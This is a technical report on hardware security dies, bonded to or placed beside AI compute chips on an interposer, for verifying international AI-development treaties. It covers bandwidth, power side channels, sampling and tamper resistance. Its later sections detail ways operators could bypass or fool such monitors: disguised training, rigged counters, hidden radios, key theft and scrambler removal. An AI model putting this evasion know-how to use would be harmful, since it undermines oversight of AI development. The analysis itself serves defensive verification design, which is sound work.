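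Neither monitor can be more reliable than the signals it receives. The cache monitor, for example, cannot independently check the program number. The researchers allow for design mistakes and malicious software in the processor, but they exclude hidden malicious circuits and physical tampering, which are the main threats under a treaty.

### What the researchers tested

Valamehr and colleagues tested the switches, the monitor and the locked cache separately. They simulated the switches in SPICE, a standard program for analysing circuits, using models of transistors from a 45-nanometre process. The resistors kept the signals flowing when no security die was attached, and the die's voltages controlled the switches as intended when one was. The signals needed an extra amplifying circuit after each switch to restore their strength.

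To evaluate the monitor, the researchers used design software to fit a simple cache onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The cache could run at about 151 megahertz both with and without the monitor. The monitor alone could run at 217 megahertz, so the cache limited the combined design's speed.

This test put both circuits on one flat chip, so it left out the posts. To allow for them, the researchers used a worst-case delay of 0.29 nanoseconds from an earlier study, for a signal crossing from one corner of a die to the opposite corner of the die above. This delay would lengthen the monitor's cycle from about 4.6 to 4.9 nanoseconds, still well below the cache's 6.6.

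On a faster chip running at 2 gigahertz, a cycle lasts 0.5 nanoseconds, so the same trip would take more than half of it. The trip would be shorter if the monitor were directly above or below the circuit it monitors. The delay matters most for enforcement, where the security die may have to approve an operation before the chip can continue. A monitor that only reports could take many cycles to process the signals it receives.

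The researchers also simulated 19 of the 26 programs in SPEC 2000, an earlier edition of the benchmarks that Chacon and colleagues used. They ran each program with a full 32-kilobyte cache and again with a quarter of it locked for the encryption program. Locking that quarter reduced instructions completed per cycle by 0.2 percent on average. This result measures the effect of losing part of a cache, not the effect of stacking, and an AI chip that monitors matrix multiplication would not lock its cache.

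Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues had not yet built a stacked chip when they published their 2013 journal article, which has almost the same title as the 2012 report. They left a prototype to future work.

### What taps cost, and what the researchers compared them with

Taps should take up little room on the compute die. Valamehr and colleagues cite the 2006 study's estimate that passive monitoring, which uses only taps, adds less than 2 percent to the processor's area. They attribute the increase to the space designers must reserve in every wiring layer for a tap to reach the surface.

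The 2006 study also gives a much lower figure, which covers only the transistor layer. Mysore and colleagues considered adding 1,024 taps to a Pentium 4, an Intel desktop processor, to copy instructions, memory addresses, register contents and other signals. The circuits that drive the taps would occupy 0.021 square millimetres, or about 0.008 percent of the chip, and raise its power use by at most 0.9 percent.

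Mysore and colleagues calculated that collecting the same signals at the edge of the processor would take 5.7 metres of wire and about 20,000 amplifying circuits, which would consume nearly 6 watts. With a stacked die, each tap needs one such circuit and no wire across the processor. The numbers would be different for an AI chip, but the same problem would arise because a large die has many busy circuits far from its edges.

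The researchers also compare stacking with a coprocessor, a separate security chip elsewhere on the circuit board. According to the 2010 paper, a coprocessor can exchange up to 8 bytes at a time at about 400 megahertz, and each exchange takes more than 200 processor cycles. A stacked die can exchange 128 bytes at a time at more than 2 gigahertz. By these figures, stacking provides at least 80 times the bandwidth, or about 256 gigabytes per second.

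Valamehr and colleagues did not compare stacking with a die on an interposer, and much of stacking's advantage over a coprocessor does not apply in that comparison. One stack of HBM4 memory already sends around 2 terabytes per second across an interposer, about eight times the 2010 figure for a stacked die. Stacked connections have improved since then too, but bandwidth alone no longer decides between the two designs. The researchers also object that a coprocessor would expose internal signals to tampering on the circuit board, but wires in an interposer are at least inside the package.

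A security die on an interposer could also receive some of the compute die's internal signals, through taps that use nearby microbumps. Bonding's remaining advantage is that it allows more taps and more freedom to place them where they are useful, since microbumps are sparser and the compute die needs most of them for power and memory.

### What face-to-face bonding changes

The researchers mostly drew their stacks face-to-back, with posts passing through the silicon of one die to reach the other. The posts in the 2006 study are 5 micrometres wide and 50 long. Taps don't need such long posts if the dies are bonded face-to-face.

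The drawback of a face-to-face stack is that it needs TSVs to reach the package's external pins, whereas the lower die in a face-to-back stack can keep its ordinary connections, as Valamehr, Huffmire and colleagues point out in *A Qualitative Security Analysis of a New Class of 3-D Integrated Crypto*.

One of the two dies must contain these TSVs, and the choice determines which die depends on the other. The table shows the main options, including a newer type of compute die that receives power through its back.

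| Position of the security die | Path of the compute die's power | Path of its outside signals |
|---|---|---|
| Underneath, covering the whole compute die | Through the security die | Through the security die |
| Underneath, covering part of it | Mostly around the security die | Through or around the security die, depending on its position |
| On top of an ordinary compute die | Up through the compute die's own silicon | Up through the compute die's own silicon |
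| On top of a compute die with power wiring on its back | Directly into the compute die's back | Through the compute die's back |

A security die underneath the compute die sits between it and the rest of the machine. The security die's designers decide how signals pass through it, so they can monitor the compute die's outside traffic without relying on taps that somebody else designed. This gives the verifying state much of what it would get from a gateway on the interposer, plus access to the compute die's internal signals.

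The security die could also compare the two kinds of evidence. If the taps showed an idle chip while the memory links were busy, the mismatch would justify an alarm. Huffmire and colleagues suggest a similar check on a smaller scale, capturing the same value at several points in a circuit to detect errors. They also suggest that the second die could repeat some of the processor's calculations and check the results.

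However, a security die in the signal path can observe or control a signal only if its circuits are connected to that signal. A TSV can carry a signal straight through the die without touching any of them. Designers must connect a monitor to observe the signal, and to block it they must end it in the security die's circuits and retransmit it from the other side. Doing this for every memory link would create the same bandwidth problem as a gateway die on the interposer.

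A security die on top of the compute die is in a weaker position than one underneath, because its power and external connection normally come up through the compute die. Huffmire and colleagues argue that a security die can do trustworthy work alongside an untrusted processor only if it does not depend on that processor. They consider it ideal for each die to have its own external connection, though this may be expensive. Their next choice is for the processor to depend on the security die, although this may slow the processor's communications if the security die comes from an older factory. They rank a security die that depends on the processor last, so by their standard the security die belongs underneath.

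Signed reports make this dependence less dangerous when the goal is only verification. A compute die that carries the reports could delay or discard them, but it could not forge them without the security die's key, and the verifying state would notice if reports were missing. Losing power is a more serious problem, since the compute die might switch the security die off, do forbidden work and switch it on again. The security die would need a reliable way to detect the gap. Huffmire and colleagues list several ways to give the security die independent connections, including dedicated pins, short-range radio and optical links, and they also suggest wireless power. Most of these would require changes to the package or the circuit board.

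### Covering all or part of the compute die

In their 2006 proposal, Mysore and colleagues assumed that the added die would be as large as the processor. They estimated that about 1,000 external signal connections and another 1,000 for power and ground would have to pass through it, but they did not expect this to be a serious problem because the added die would be mostly empty. An AI chip needs many more connections. A single stack of HBM4 memory has 2,048 data wires, and the compute die can draw more than 1,000 amperes.

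A full-size security die can have taps anywhere on the compute die's face, and nothing can enter or leave the compute die without passing through it. But it is expensive for what it does. The largest AI compute dies cover around 800 square millimetres, so the 50-square-millimetre security die imagined earlier would cover only about 6 percent of one. The rest of a full-size die would be mostly blank silicon and TSVs. A full-size die would also have to match one particular compute die, much as an active interposer has to match one package.

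A small security die could be closer to a standard part, because one design could fit several AI chips if their designers agreed on a common set of connection points. But it can directly tap only the circuits within its outline. Other signals would have to reach it through long wires in the compute die, which would bring back some of the overhead that stacking avoids. Power and data could also go around the security die, so the compute die would not depend on it in the same way.

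Putting a small security die underneath the compute die is also mechanically awkward. It has to fit in the narrow gap between the compute die and the interposer, or in a recess in the interposer. Manufacturers can grind dies to 10 to 50 micrometres thick, but the connections around the security die would still have to be taller than ordinary microbumps. The part of the compute die directly above the security die would also need power, either through TSVs in the security die or through wires from the side.

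A small security die may work best at the edge of the compute die, under the circuits that communicate with other chips. A narrow die there could intercept the traffic leaving the package while power entered through the rest of the compute die's face. But it would have few taps in the middle of the compute die, where most of the calculation happens. No published design appears to use this arrangement for treaty verification.

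### When power comes in through the back

Chip makers have begun to move power wiring from the front of a die to its back. This leaves more room for signal wiring on the front and gives power a shorter route to the transistors. Intel sells processors built this way, and TSMC has developed a similar process for AI and other high-performance chips.

To make such a die, the manufacturer attaches the face of the wafer to a blank piece of silicon for support, thins the back until it is close to the transistors, and builds the power wiring there. The finished die lies face up in the package. Power enters from below, through the back, and outside signals also pass through the back to reach the interposer.

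A security die could in principle replace some of the blank silicon on top. It would be face-to-face with the compute die, close to its internal signals, and would not have to carry the compute die's power. The compute die would already be designed to lie face up, so it would not need a special set of TSVs for this. These are substantial engineering advantages over bonding a security die to an ordinary compute die.

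For the verifying state, the disadvantage is that the outside signals would leave through the compute die's back. A security die underneath could still intercept them, but its taps would have to pass through the power wiring to reach the internal signals. With power on the back, it is therefore hard to place a single security die both in the path of the outside traffic and face-to-face with the internal wiring.

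The designer could route outside signals up through the compute die to a security die on top, then back down. This would put the security die back in their path, but both the upward and downward paths would run through silicon that the verifying state has not audited. A hidden connection between the two paths could bypass the security die. It might be safer to combine the two placements, using a bonded die on top to read internal signals and monitors in the interposer to check the traffic there.

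## What each placement lets the security die see

Bonding's main advantage is access to the compute die's internal signals, but this matters only if the treaty's rules depend on those signals. For rules about large-scale training, the compute die's power draw and the traffic at its edge would probably provide most of the evidence. Internal signals would help most with counting operations and recognising well-disguised work.

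### Signals at the edge and signals inside

Memory traffic is the largest flow across the edge. It includes the model's weights, the data the model is processing and intermediate results too big to keep on the die. Chip-to-chip traffic carries results between compute dies working on the same model. Nvidia's chips send it over links called NVLink. Host traffic comes from the server's main processor over a standard connection called PCIe and includes kernels, the small programs that the compute die runs. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 can move about 3 terabytes per second to and from memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe.

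A monitor at the edge of the compute die can detect a kernel arriving but can't observe its execution. Taps inside the die could show when it issues each instruction, how busy its arithmetic units are and what it reads from on-chip memory. They could also copy the die's performance counters, which keep running totals of such events.

The edge monitor also misses how often the compute die reuses data. An H100 can perform about 660 simple operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. When it writes text for a single user, it may use each weight only once per fetch. In training, it processes many examples together and may use each weight hundreds of times per fetch. Two workloads with the same memory traffic can therefore differ a hundredfold in computation.

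A large training run cannot stay inside the compute die. On-chip memory typically holds a few hundred megabytes at most, while a large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so the weights and their updates must repeatedly cross the die's edge. A host state might disguise this traffic as permitted work, but it could not keep the traffic off the memory links.

If the compute die encrypted everything it sent, a security die on the interposer without the keys would see only the volume and timing of the traffic. The H100 can already encrypt PCIe traffic to protect its users' data. The parties could require the compute die to send its data unencrypted as far as the security die, which would then encrypt whatever leaves the package. A bonded security die could instead tap the data before the compute die encrypts it.

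### Which signals each rule needs

The table matches common treaty rules to these signals. The last column is an inference, because no study has compared the two kinds of monitoring on the same chip.

| What the rule limits | Useful signals at the edge | What internal taps would add |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips working together | Chip-to-chip and network traffic | Very little |
| Type of workload | Power draw; volume and timing of traffic | Help with disguised workloads |
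| Total computation behind a model | Sources of incoming data; kernels; power draw | A direct count of operations |
| Training data or choice of model | Content of host and memory traffic | Access to data that the die encrypts |

A limit on cluster size is the easiest to check from the edge. In a protocol that Petrie and Aarne describe, each security device creates a key for its chip's outgoing data and shares it only with the devices of approved chips. Other chips cannot read the data, so the devices can determine which chips can work together.

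To enforce a cap on total computation, the devices have to pass on operation counts along with their chips' results. Petrie and Aarne propose that every device keep a log of all the chips that could have contributed to its data, with the highest operation count it has received for each. Listing the chips separately prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each device kept only a running total, A's device would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Separate entries give the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes.

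The device at the edge of the cluster also has to check for results from an earlier run that re-enter disguised as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest recording a hash (a short code that changes if the data changes) of all outside data there, so that an auditor can check the source later.

Counting the operations on the local chip is harder. A kernel that multiplies an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix performs about 2*mkn* operations. An edge monitor that read the kernel and the matrix sizes could calculate the operations per run, but it would have to infer how many times the kernel ran. It could instead assume that the chip worked at full speed whenever it had power, but real workloads run well below full speed, so this would overstate the total, perhaps by a factor of two or more. That error could be acceptable under a generous cap, but internal taps would suit a strict cap better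 because they could count the operations as they happened.

### What power draw shows about the workload

Inspectors could try to identify a chip's workload from general measurements such as power draw and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that earlier successes with this approach did not involve operators trying to hide something. Researchers have since tested it on disguised workloads.

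In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished the three with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because the chip's current briefly dips during the optimizer update, the step that adjusts the model's weights. The current dips because the chip spends much of this step waiting for memory.

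They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three, and this method caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth mixed inference with short updates using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to the model. The classifier caught this disguise 48 to 88 percent of the time, and an extra rule that detected the dip in current raised the rate to at least 98 percent.

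In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the monitor learned the normal current of the work the operator had declared, rather than what training looks like, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

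The method depends on clean recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one disguised run entirely. The experiment also used a very small model on a single chip, and the operator did not adapt to the monitor.

Neither study needed a tap inside the chip, and power sensors in an active interposer could make a similar measurement under either placement. The parties may therefore be able to check what kind of work a chip is doing without bonding anything to it.

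Internal signals could still help with the hardest disguises. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. The classifier recognised training with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine types of chip, but caught the hardest disguise only 43 percent of the time. More detailed counters describe each kernel separately, but the debugging tool that collects them adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to a program's running time. A bonded security die might copy the same counters through taps without slowing the program.

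### How many connections fit

The pitch of the connections limits how much data can reach the security die. On a square grid with a pitch of *p* micrometres, each connection occupies *p*² square micrometres. One square millimetre therefore holds 1,000,000/*p*² connections, and halving the pitch quadruples that number.

Microbumps are the main limit on what a security die on the interposer can see. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports that a current Intel processor has a pitch of 45 micrometres, or about 490 bumps per square millimetre. Intel has validated a pitch of about 36 micrometres and is testing 25, which would allow 1,600 bumps per square millimetre. Below 25 micrometres, each bump contains so little solder that short circuits and broken connections become much more likely. TrendForce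 puts TSMC's microbumps at over 30 micrometres and says the goal is in the teens.

Hybrid bonding provides far denser connections. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today*, TSMC offered a 9-micrometre pitch in 2023 and a 6-micrometre pitch in 2025, and plans to reach 4.5 in 2029. These pitches allow about 12,000, 28,000 and 49,000 connections per square millimetre. TSMC expects its 2029 process to have 1.8 times the connection density of an earlier one, which matches the step from 6 to 4.5 micrometres.

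Some of the pads have to carry power or ground instead of signals, and Tom's Hardware gives a practical figure of 14,000 signals per square millimetre for face-to-face stacking. Face-to-back stacking allows only about 1,500, according to the chip designer Broadcom, because TSVs take up much more room than bonding pads. That is no denser than the microbumps Intel is testing, so most of the gain in density depends on putting the dies face-to-face.

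TSMC's first generation of this technology supported only face-to-back stacking. One of the first face-to-face products will be Monaka, a Fujitsu processor that Broadcom aims to mass-produce in 2027. Monaka still uses the 9-micrometre pitch, and it stacks processor dies on memory dies. Bonding a security die to an AI chip would be a further step, because both dies are logic.

With so many pads available, the wiring inside the dies may limit how many signals reach the security die. *Network Design for Wafer-Scale Systems with Wafer-on-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* (2026) explains that hybrid bonds behave much like a chip's own upper wiring and do not need the special transmitting and receiving circuits of an ordinary link between dies. But each signal still needs a wire from its source to a pad, and a crowded compute die may have little room for it.

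### Copying the memory traffic

To receive a copy of everything that an H100 exchanges with its memory, the security die would need to take in 3 terabytes per second, or 24 terabits per second. That requires 24,000 wires at 1 gigabit per second each. At 14,000 signals per square millimetre, these wires would take up about 1.7 square millimetres of a face-to-face bond.

Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip moves much more data, with a listed memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had lowered this figure from 22. Copying 19.2 terabytes per second takes 153,600 of the same wires.

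| Connection | Signals per mm² | Area for 3 TB/s | Area for 19.2 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face bond | 14,000 | 1.7 mm² | 11 mm² |
| Face-to-back stack with TSVs | 1,500 | 16 mm² | 102 mm² |
| Microbumps at 25 micrometres | 1,600 | 15 mm² | 96 mm² |
| Microbumps at 45 micrometres | 490 | 49 mm² | 313 mm² |

The microbump rows are optimistic because they assume that every bump carries data. Even so, the comparison understates the interposer's capacity, because its wires can run much faster than 1 gigabit per second. UCIe 2.0, an open industry standard for links between dies, allows up to 32 gigabits per second per wire. At that speed, 750 wires could carry the H100's memory traffic.

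The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (2024) gives a maximum of about 1.3 terabytes per second per millimetre of die edge for links across an interposer. At that rate, copying the H100's memory traffic would take about 2.3 millimetres of edge, and copying Rubin's would take about 15. The maximum appears to count both directions, and copies travel in only one, so a standard link would need about twice as much edge, or 4.6 and 29 millimetres. The longest side of the largest die is only 33 millimetres, and other links already occupy most of the die's edges. Das Sharma's *UCIe 3.0 Specification* describes links with 1.7 to 2 times the bandwidth per millimetre, but copying Rubin's traffic would still take around 15 millimetres of a standard link.

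Fast links also use more energy. The consortium's target is 0.25 picojoules per bit across an interposer and less than 0.05 through a bonded stack with a 9-micrometre pitch. At those rates, copying all of Rubin's memory traffic would use about 38 watts across an interposer and less than 8 watts through a bonded stack.

These drawbacks apply to an interposer die on a side link, which needs a separate copy of the data. Monitors in an active interposer could read the existing memory wires, and a gateway die would already have the data passing through it. Memory makers may soon provide another place for a monitor. Ahmad and colleagues describe custom memory stacks whose base die can include monitoring functions, and Nvidia has announced that its Feynman generation will use custom memory. The density of hybrid bonding is therefore a weak reason to choose it for monitoring memory traffic.

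Most internal signals don't need that density either. A compute die might have 192 computing units, each with a 64-bit counter of the operations it has performed. One wire per unit, running at 1 gigabit per second, could send each counter's value more than 15 million times a second. The 192 wires would fit in about 0.4 square millimetres of 45-micrometre microbumps, so an interposer die could receive the counts if the compute die's designer routed them to it.

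### Why copying is easier than interpreting

A copying circuit handles each byte once and does not need to interpret it. However, the copies soon become too large to store. One Rubin chip running at full memory speed would produce about 1.7 exabytes (1.7 million terabytes) of copies a day, so the security die has to process the data as it arrives or discard most of it.

Even simple processing is expensive at these speeds. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting data with a standard method takes about 75 operations per byte. They compare this with the H100's capacity of 1.98 quadrillion simple operations per second:

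- Encrypting all NVLink traffic, at 900 gigabytes per second, would take about 3 percent of that capacity.
- Encrypting all memory traffic, at 3,000 gigabytes per second, would take about 11 percent.
- Encrypting all PCIe traffic, at 128 gigabytes per second, would take about 0.5 percent. Their printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses 3,000 gigabytes per second, but the result is correct for 128.

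A security die with 1/192 of the compute die's processing power, the fraction Petrie and Aarne have in mind, could therefore encrypt the PCIe traffic and do almost nothing else. Dedicated encryption circuits would be much more efficient. But no such shortcut exists for checking the chip's calculations, because a security die that repeated all of them would need to be as fast as the compute die.

Interpreting the results is harder still, because a chip doing its share of a huge training run may appear to be performing ordinary matrix multiplications. Identifying the purpose of the work requires combining evidence from many chips, which a single security die cannot do.

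One solution is to record the evidence on the spot and interpret it elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. A separate cluster would later rerun the recorded inputs, check that they produce the recorded outputs and assess whether the work was legal. The device would sit at the data centre's connection to the outside world, but the paper notes that further taps on the internal network could directly capture the numbers used in the computation. A security die in the package could similarly record the traffic of one chip without having to understand the workload.

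### Sampling

The security die can check samples instead of examining everything. Baker and colleagues suggest recording a random sample of the data that chips exchange and comparing it with the work the host state has declared. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the security processor recompute randomly chosen parts of a result. Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations, but recomputing one number in the answer takes about 16,000.

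Sampling works well against large violations. Suppose the security die examines one block of data in every thousand, chosen at random, and can recognise every forbidden block it examines. A violation involving 10,000 blocks then has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping notice, while one involving 100 blocks escapes about 90 percent of the time. Sampling therefore suits a cap on training much better than a rule against copying a small file out of the data centre.

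It also greatly reduces the number of wires. One-thousandth of Rubin's memory traffic is about 19 gigabytes per second, which 154 wires could carry at 1 gigabit per second each. Connecting those wires would take only about 0.3 square millimetres, even with 45-micrometre microbumps.

Sampling saves those wires only if something selects the sample before the data reaches the security die. On a side link, a circuit inside the compute die would make that selection, and the die's untrusted designer could make it skip forbidden work. A bonded die with thousands of taps could receive all the data and make its own secret selection. A gateway die or a monitor in an active interposer could do the same for traffic at the edge. Dense connections are therefore most useful for keeping the compute die from controlling which data is sampled.

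A security die with few connections could also test the chip directly. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes storing known data in the chip's memory and issuing challenges at random times. To answer, the chip must use the stored data in a calculation that depends heavily on memory speed, and the challenger checks both the answer and how long it took. A late answer could mean that the operator had moved the data elsewhere to free up memory for other work. Either placement has enough bandwidth for the small challenges and answers, but they provide evidence about how the chip's memory is used rather than a record of its work.

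## How each placement could be bypassed or deceived

A bonded security die is probably much harder to bypass in a finished package than one connected through interposer wires, because it sits micrometres from the circuits it monitors, behind a joint that nobody can open cleanly. But the compute die's designer can weaken the security die in either placement before the first chip leaves the factory, and putting the two dies closer together does little to prevent that.

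### Three failures and the traces they leave

Somebody could disconnect the security die so that it observes nothing. The compute die could also send traffic along a route that the security die does not monitor, or send the security die signals that misrepresent the work being done. The table lists what each failure would require, inferred from the layouts and the studies discussed below.

| Failure | What somebody would have to alter | Likely stage | Trace |
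|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection on an interposer | The wires or microbumps of the link | Assembly or field | Missing reports; an opened package |
| Disconnection of a bonded die | The bond, or the switches behind the taps | Field for the bond; design for the switches | Missing reports; severe damage if somebody attacked the bond |
| Unwatched route on an interposer | The interposer's wiring and the compute die's connections to it | Design or assembly | An undeclared wire in every package |
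| Unwatched route past a bonded die | The compute die's internal circuits, or the vertical connections in the security die | Design | Extra circuits; unexplained power draw |
| False signals, either placement | The circuits that feed the taps | Design | Readings that disagree with power draw or traffic |

The stage at which an attack happens matters because an attacker has to tamper with finished packages one by one, whereas a change to the compute die's design appears in every copy at no extra cost.

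Packages with several dies also give an attacker more places to make such a change. *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology* (2020) judges that stacked and interposer-based chips are more vulnerable than ordinary ones to hidden circuits inserted during design and manufacture, although a separate trusted die can help to detect them later. In *ToSHI*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide malicious changes in the interposer as well as the dies. Only a die's own design house has the information needed to validate it, they note, and in a treaty that design house may be the party under suspicion.

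### Cutting the security die off

Inspectors would easily notice a crude disconnection, because the security die's reports would stop or show the compute die as always idle. Chips do break, so the host state could declare the package faulty, but inspectors could then ask to see it, and they would be unlikely to accept the same excuse for thousands of chips. To hide the disconnection, the host state would have to keep feeding the security die plausible signals, or steal its secret key and sign false reports.

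The link to a die on the interposer crosses the gap between two dies, where somebody who opened the package could reach it without removing either die. Interposer connections are also fairly coarse. *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (Shayan, Basu and Karri, 2020) compares bumps 40 to 50 micrometres apart with wires about 0.14 micrometres wide inside a chip, and concludes that the wide spacing makes a system easier to reverse-engineer. Newer bumps are finer, but even a 25-micrometre pitch is four times that of current hybrid bonds.

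Hybrid bonds lie between the two dies, so an attacker has to go through one die or separate the pair to reach them. Valamehr and colleagues consider separating bonded dies significantly harder than probing the wires on a circuit board. Probing a single vertical connection is also difficult and may break it. But they also say that professional attackers have the equipment to grind a die away, and they leave secure protocols for the connection between the dies to future work. Interposer wires are better protected than circuit board wires, so bonding should have a smaller advantage over an interposer, though nobody appears to have measured it.

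The attacker's aim also matters. A thief who wants a secret can destroy the chip to get it, but a host state that wants forbidden computation needs a compute die that still works. Gu and colleagues argue that nobody can remove bonded layers without harming the chip's normal function. Their argument is strong when the host state is trying to free a compute die from its monitor, but weaker when it wants only the security die's key, because it could sacrifice one package and use the key to sign reports for a compute die diverted before assembly. Giving every security die its own key would at least force the host state to repeat the attack for each chip.

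### Making the security die necessary

If somebody cuts off a security die that only listens, the compute die carries on as before.

The parties could instead use a security die that the compute die cannot run without. Cryptographic pairing is one method, but it relies on the compute die's unaudited circuits. Routing the compute die's memory or network traffic through the security die avoids this reliance, because bypassing the security die would also cut off that traffic, which the compute die needs.

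An attacker could replace the security die with a dummy that passes everything through. On an interposer, a skilled laboratory might manage this after assembly, since the two dies have separate joints. If the security die is bonded underneath the compute die, replacing it in the field would be nearly impossible without wrecking the compute die. A worker at the packaging plant could install a dummy in either placement, so both need supervised assembly, and the security die's signature has to prove that the genuine part is present.

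*InterPUF* (2026) proposes an identity check based on a physically unclonable function, a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a fingerprint. Here, the differences affect how long signals take to cross the interposer. The scheme combines these delays with signatures from the dies and is designed to resist counterfeit parts and replayed answers. Substituting a die or rerouting a wire might also change the delays, so similar measurements could perhaps reveal tampering with a security die's link.

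### Shields made of silicon and wire

Several researchers have proposed using the package's own structure to keep attackers out. The most ambitious proposal, from Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019), is to enclose a two-die stack in an "all around" shield. Layers of shield wiring would cover the outer surfaces, and vertical conductors around the edges would join them into a cage. *3D Integration*, the paper that proposes the shield, says that some earlier researchers dismissed this kind of stacking as impractical without giving evidence, but it presents the shield only as a concept.

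Their shield requires the dies to be back-to-back, with the wiring sides facing outwards, to protect the bare silicon backs, through which attackers can probe a chip or read its activity. Face-to-face bonding buries the connections between the dies, which protects the taps but leaves both backs on the outside. The buried bond might therefore give less protection against an attacker who wants the security die's key than it appears to. If the security die is on top, removing the cooler would expose its back. If it is underneath, its back faces the interposer, which provides some cover.

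Attackers can sometimes work out a secret key from a chip's heat pattern. Gu and colleagues would hide this pattern using extra layers and a controller that runs circuits to produce random, non-repeating patterns of heat. The outer layers of a stack would also blur the signals from the inner ones. The noise-generating circuits would need more power as the protected circuits became more active, and Gu and colleagues leave the balance between secrecy and power to further study. A treaty design might need this protection only around the key, which would take less power. However, neither the layers nor the noise would stop the compute die from sending false signals.

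Interposer wiring can also serve as a barrier. *Securing Heterogeneous 2.5D ICs Against IP Theft through Dynamic Interposer Obfuscation* (Talukdar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2023) proposes passing the wires between dies through a "scrambler", a network of small switches that connects the wires correctly only when it has the right key. If somebody tries to read the circuits through the chip's test access, the key keeps changing and the system stops behaving normally. The scheme is meant to address attacks by the chip's user, which earlier interposer schemes left out.

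The paper's formula gives a scrambler for 8 wires at least 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 17 million, possible settings. An attacker who removed the scrambler and reconnected the wires would face only 8!, or 40,320, possible arrangements. With 16 wires, there would be about 21 trillion arrangements. In layouts of three small systems, the scramblers raised power use by 0.2 to 2.9 percent and did not reduce the maximum clock speed, although the wiring in one system more than doubled in length.

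These figures assume that the attacker does not know the correct wiring. The parties to a treaty would probably know it, because they would have to approve the package's design. A host state with the tools could then remove the scrambler and connect the wires correctly on the first attempt. The remaining protection would be the physical difficulty of the job, which the study did not test.

The newer literature still consists mostly of proposals. Knechtel and colleagues (2026) describe a shield of metal layers and TSVs as something that stacked chips could provide. For interposers, they suggest adding trusted sensors to detect physical attacks. These sensors could help when the compute die's supplier builds in little protection.

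### Traffic that takes another route

An undeclared wire could carry traffic past a gateway die on the interposer, but the interposer's maker and the compute die's designer would have to cooperate to add it, because the compute die would need connections and circuits to use it. The wire would also be permanently present in every package, so inspectors could look for it.

A full-size security die underneath the compute die is harder to route around, because outside traffic has to cross it and both sides have examined its silicon. A security die on top is not in that traffic's path.

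The compute die's designer could also bypass bonded taps by including arithmetic units that no tap reaches and using them for undeclared work. Units that did enough work to matter in a large training run would take up space on the die and draw noticeable power. A smaller circuit that only copied secrets would be much easier to hide.

A hidden radio in the compute die could carry data past a security die in either placement. One short-range link that Huffmire and colleagues cite carries 11 gigabits per second over 14 millimetres. An H100's links to other chips carry about 650 times as much, so such a radio would be of little use for large-scale training. But it could move a 500-gigabyte model out of the package in about six minutes. A fine metal mesh around the package would probably block the signal.

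Even when all traffic passes through a monitor, the monitor may not be able to interpret it. Williams and colleagues describe a "forging attack" in which a hidden circuit uses valid cache-coherence messages to overwrite memory that its chiplet has no right to change. This attack and the GETXspy attack both get past transaction monitors, so the interposer also needs coherence checkers. A treaty monitor could have similar gaps if the AI chip uses private, undocumented protocols. Nabeel and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within a chiplet, such as secret communication between its cores.

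### Signals that misrepresent the work

The most serious objection to stacking is that someone involved in designing or manufacturing the processor could alter the circuits behind the taps so that they fail or supply false data. Nabeel and colleagues raised this in a footnote to their 2019 paper, and added in the 2020 version that it could cause the whole scheme to fail.

Suppose a security die reads a counter of the operations that a computing unit has performed. The compute die's designer could make the counter run correctly during tests but miss some operations once a hidden condition is met. The security die would then correctly record and sign a false count, even if the bond was intact, the key was safe and every report arrived on time.

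The stacking researchers do not dispute this. Their work does not cover hidden malicious circuits or physical tampering, and Huffmire and colleagues state that they do not propose stacking as a form of tamper resistance. They also assume that the processor cannot selectively change its own behaviour, which is what a rigged counter would do. They write that if somebody has compromised the processor, nobody can be sure that a connection carries the signal it is supposed to carry.

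They also do not expect testing to solve the problem. Finding any possible alteration would generally require a brute-force search, and a hidden circuit can stay inactive until the tests are over. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu cite research on hidden circuits that respond to heat and may be harder to detect in stacked chips. A laboratory might never reproduce the temperature pattern that activates one. Valamehr and colleagues repeated in 2013 that they did not believe a security die could yet make a highly trustworthy system out of a processor full of malicious circuits.

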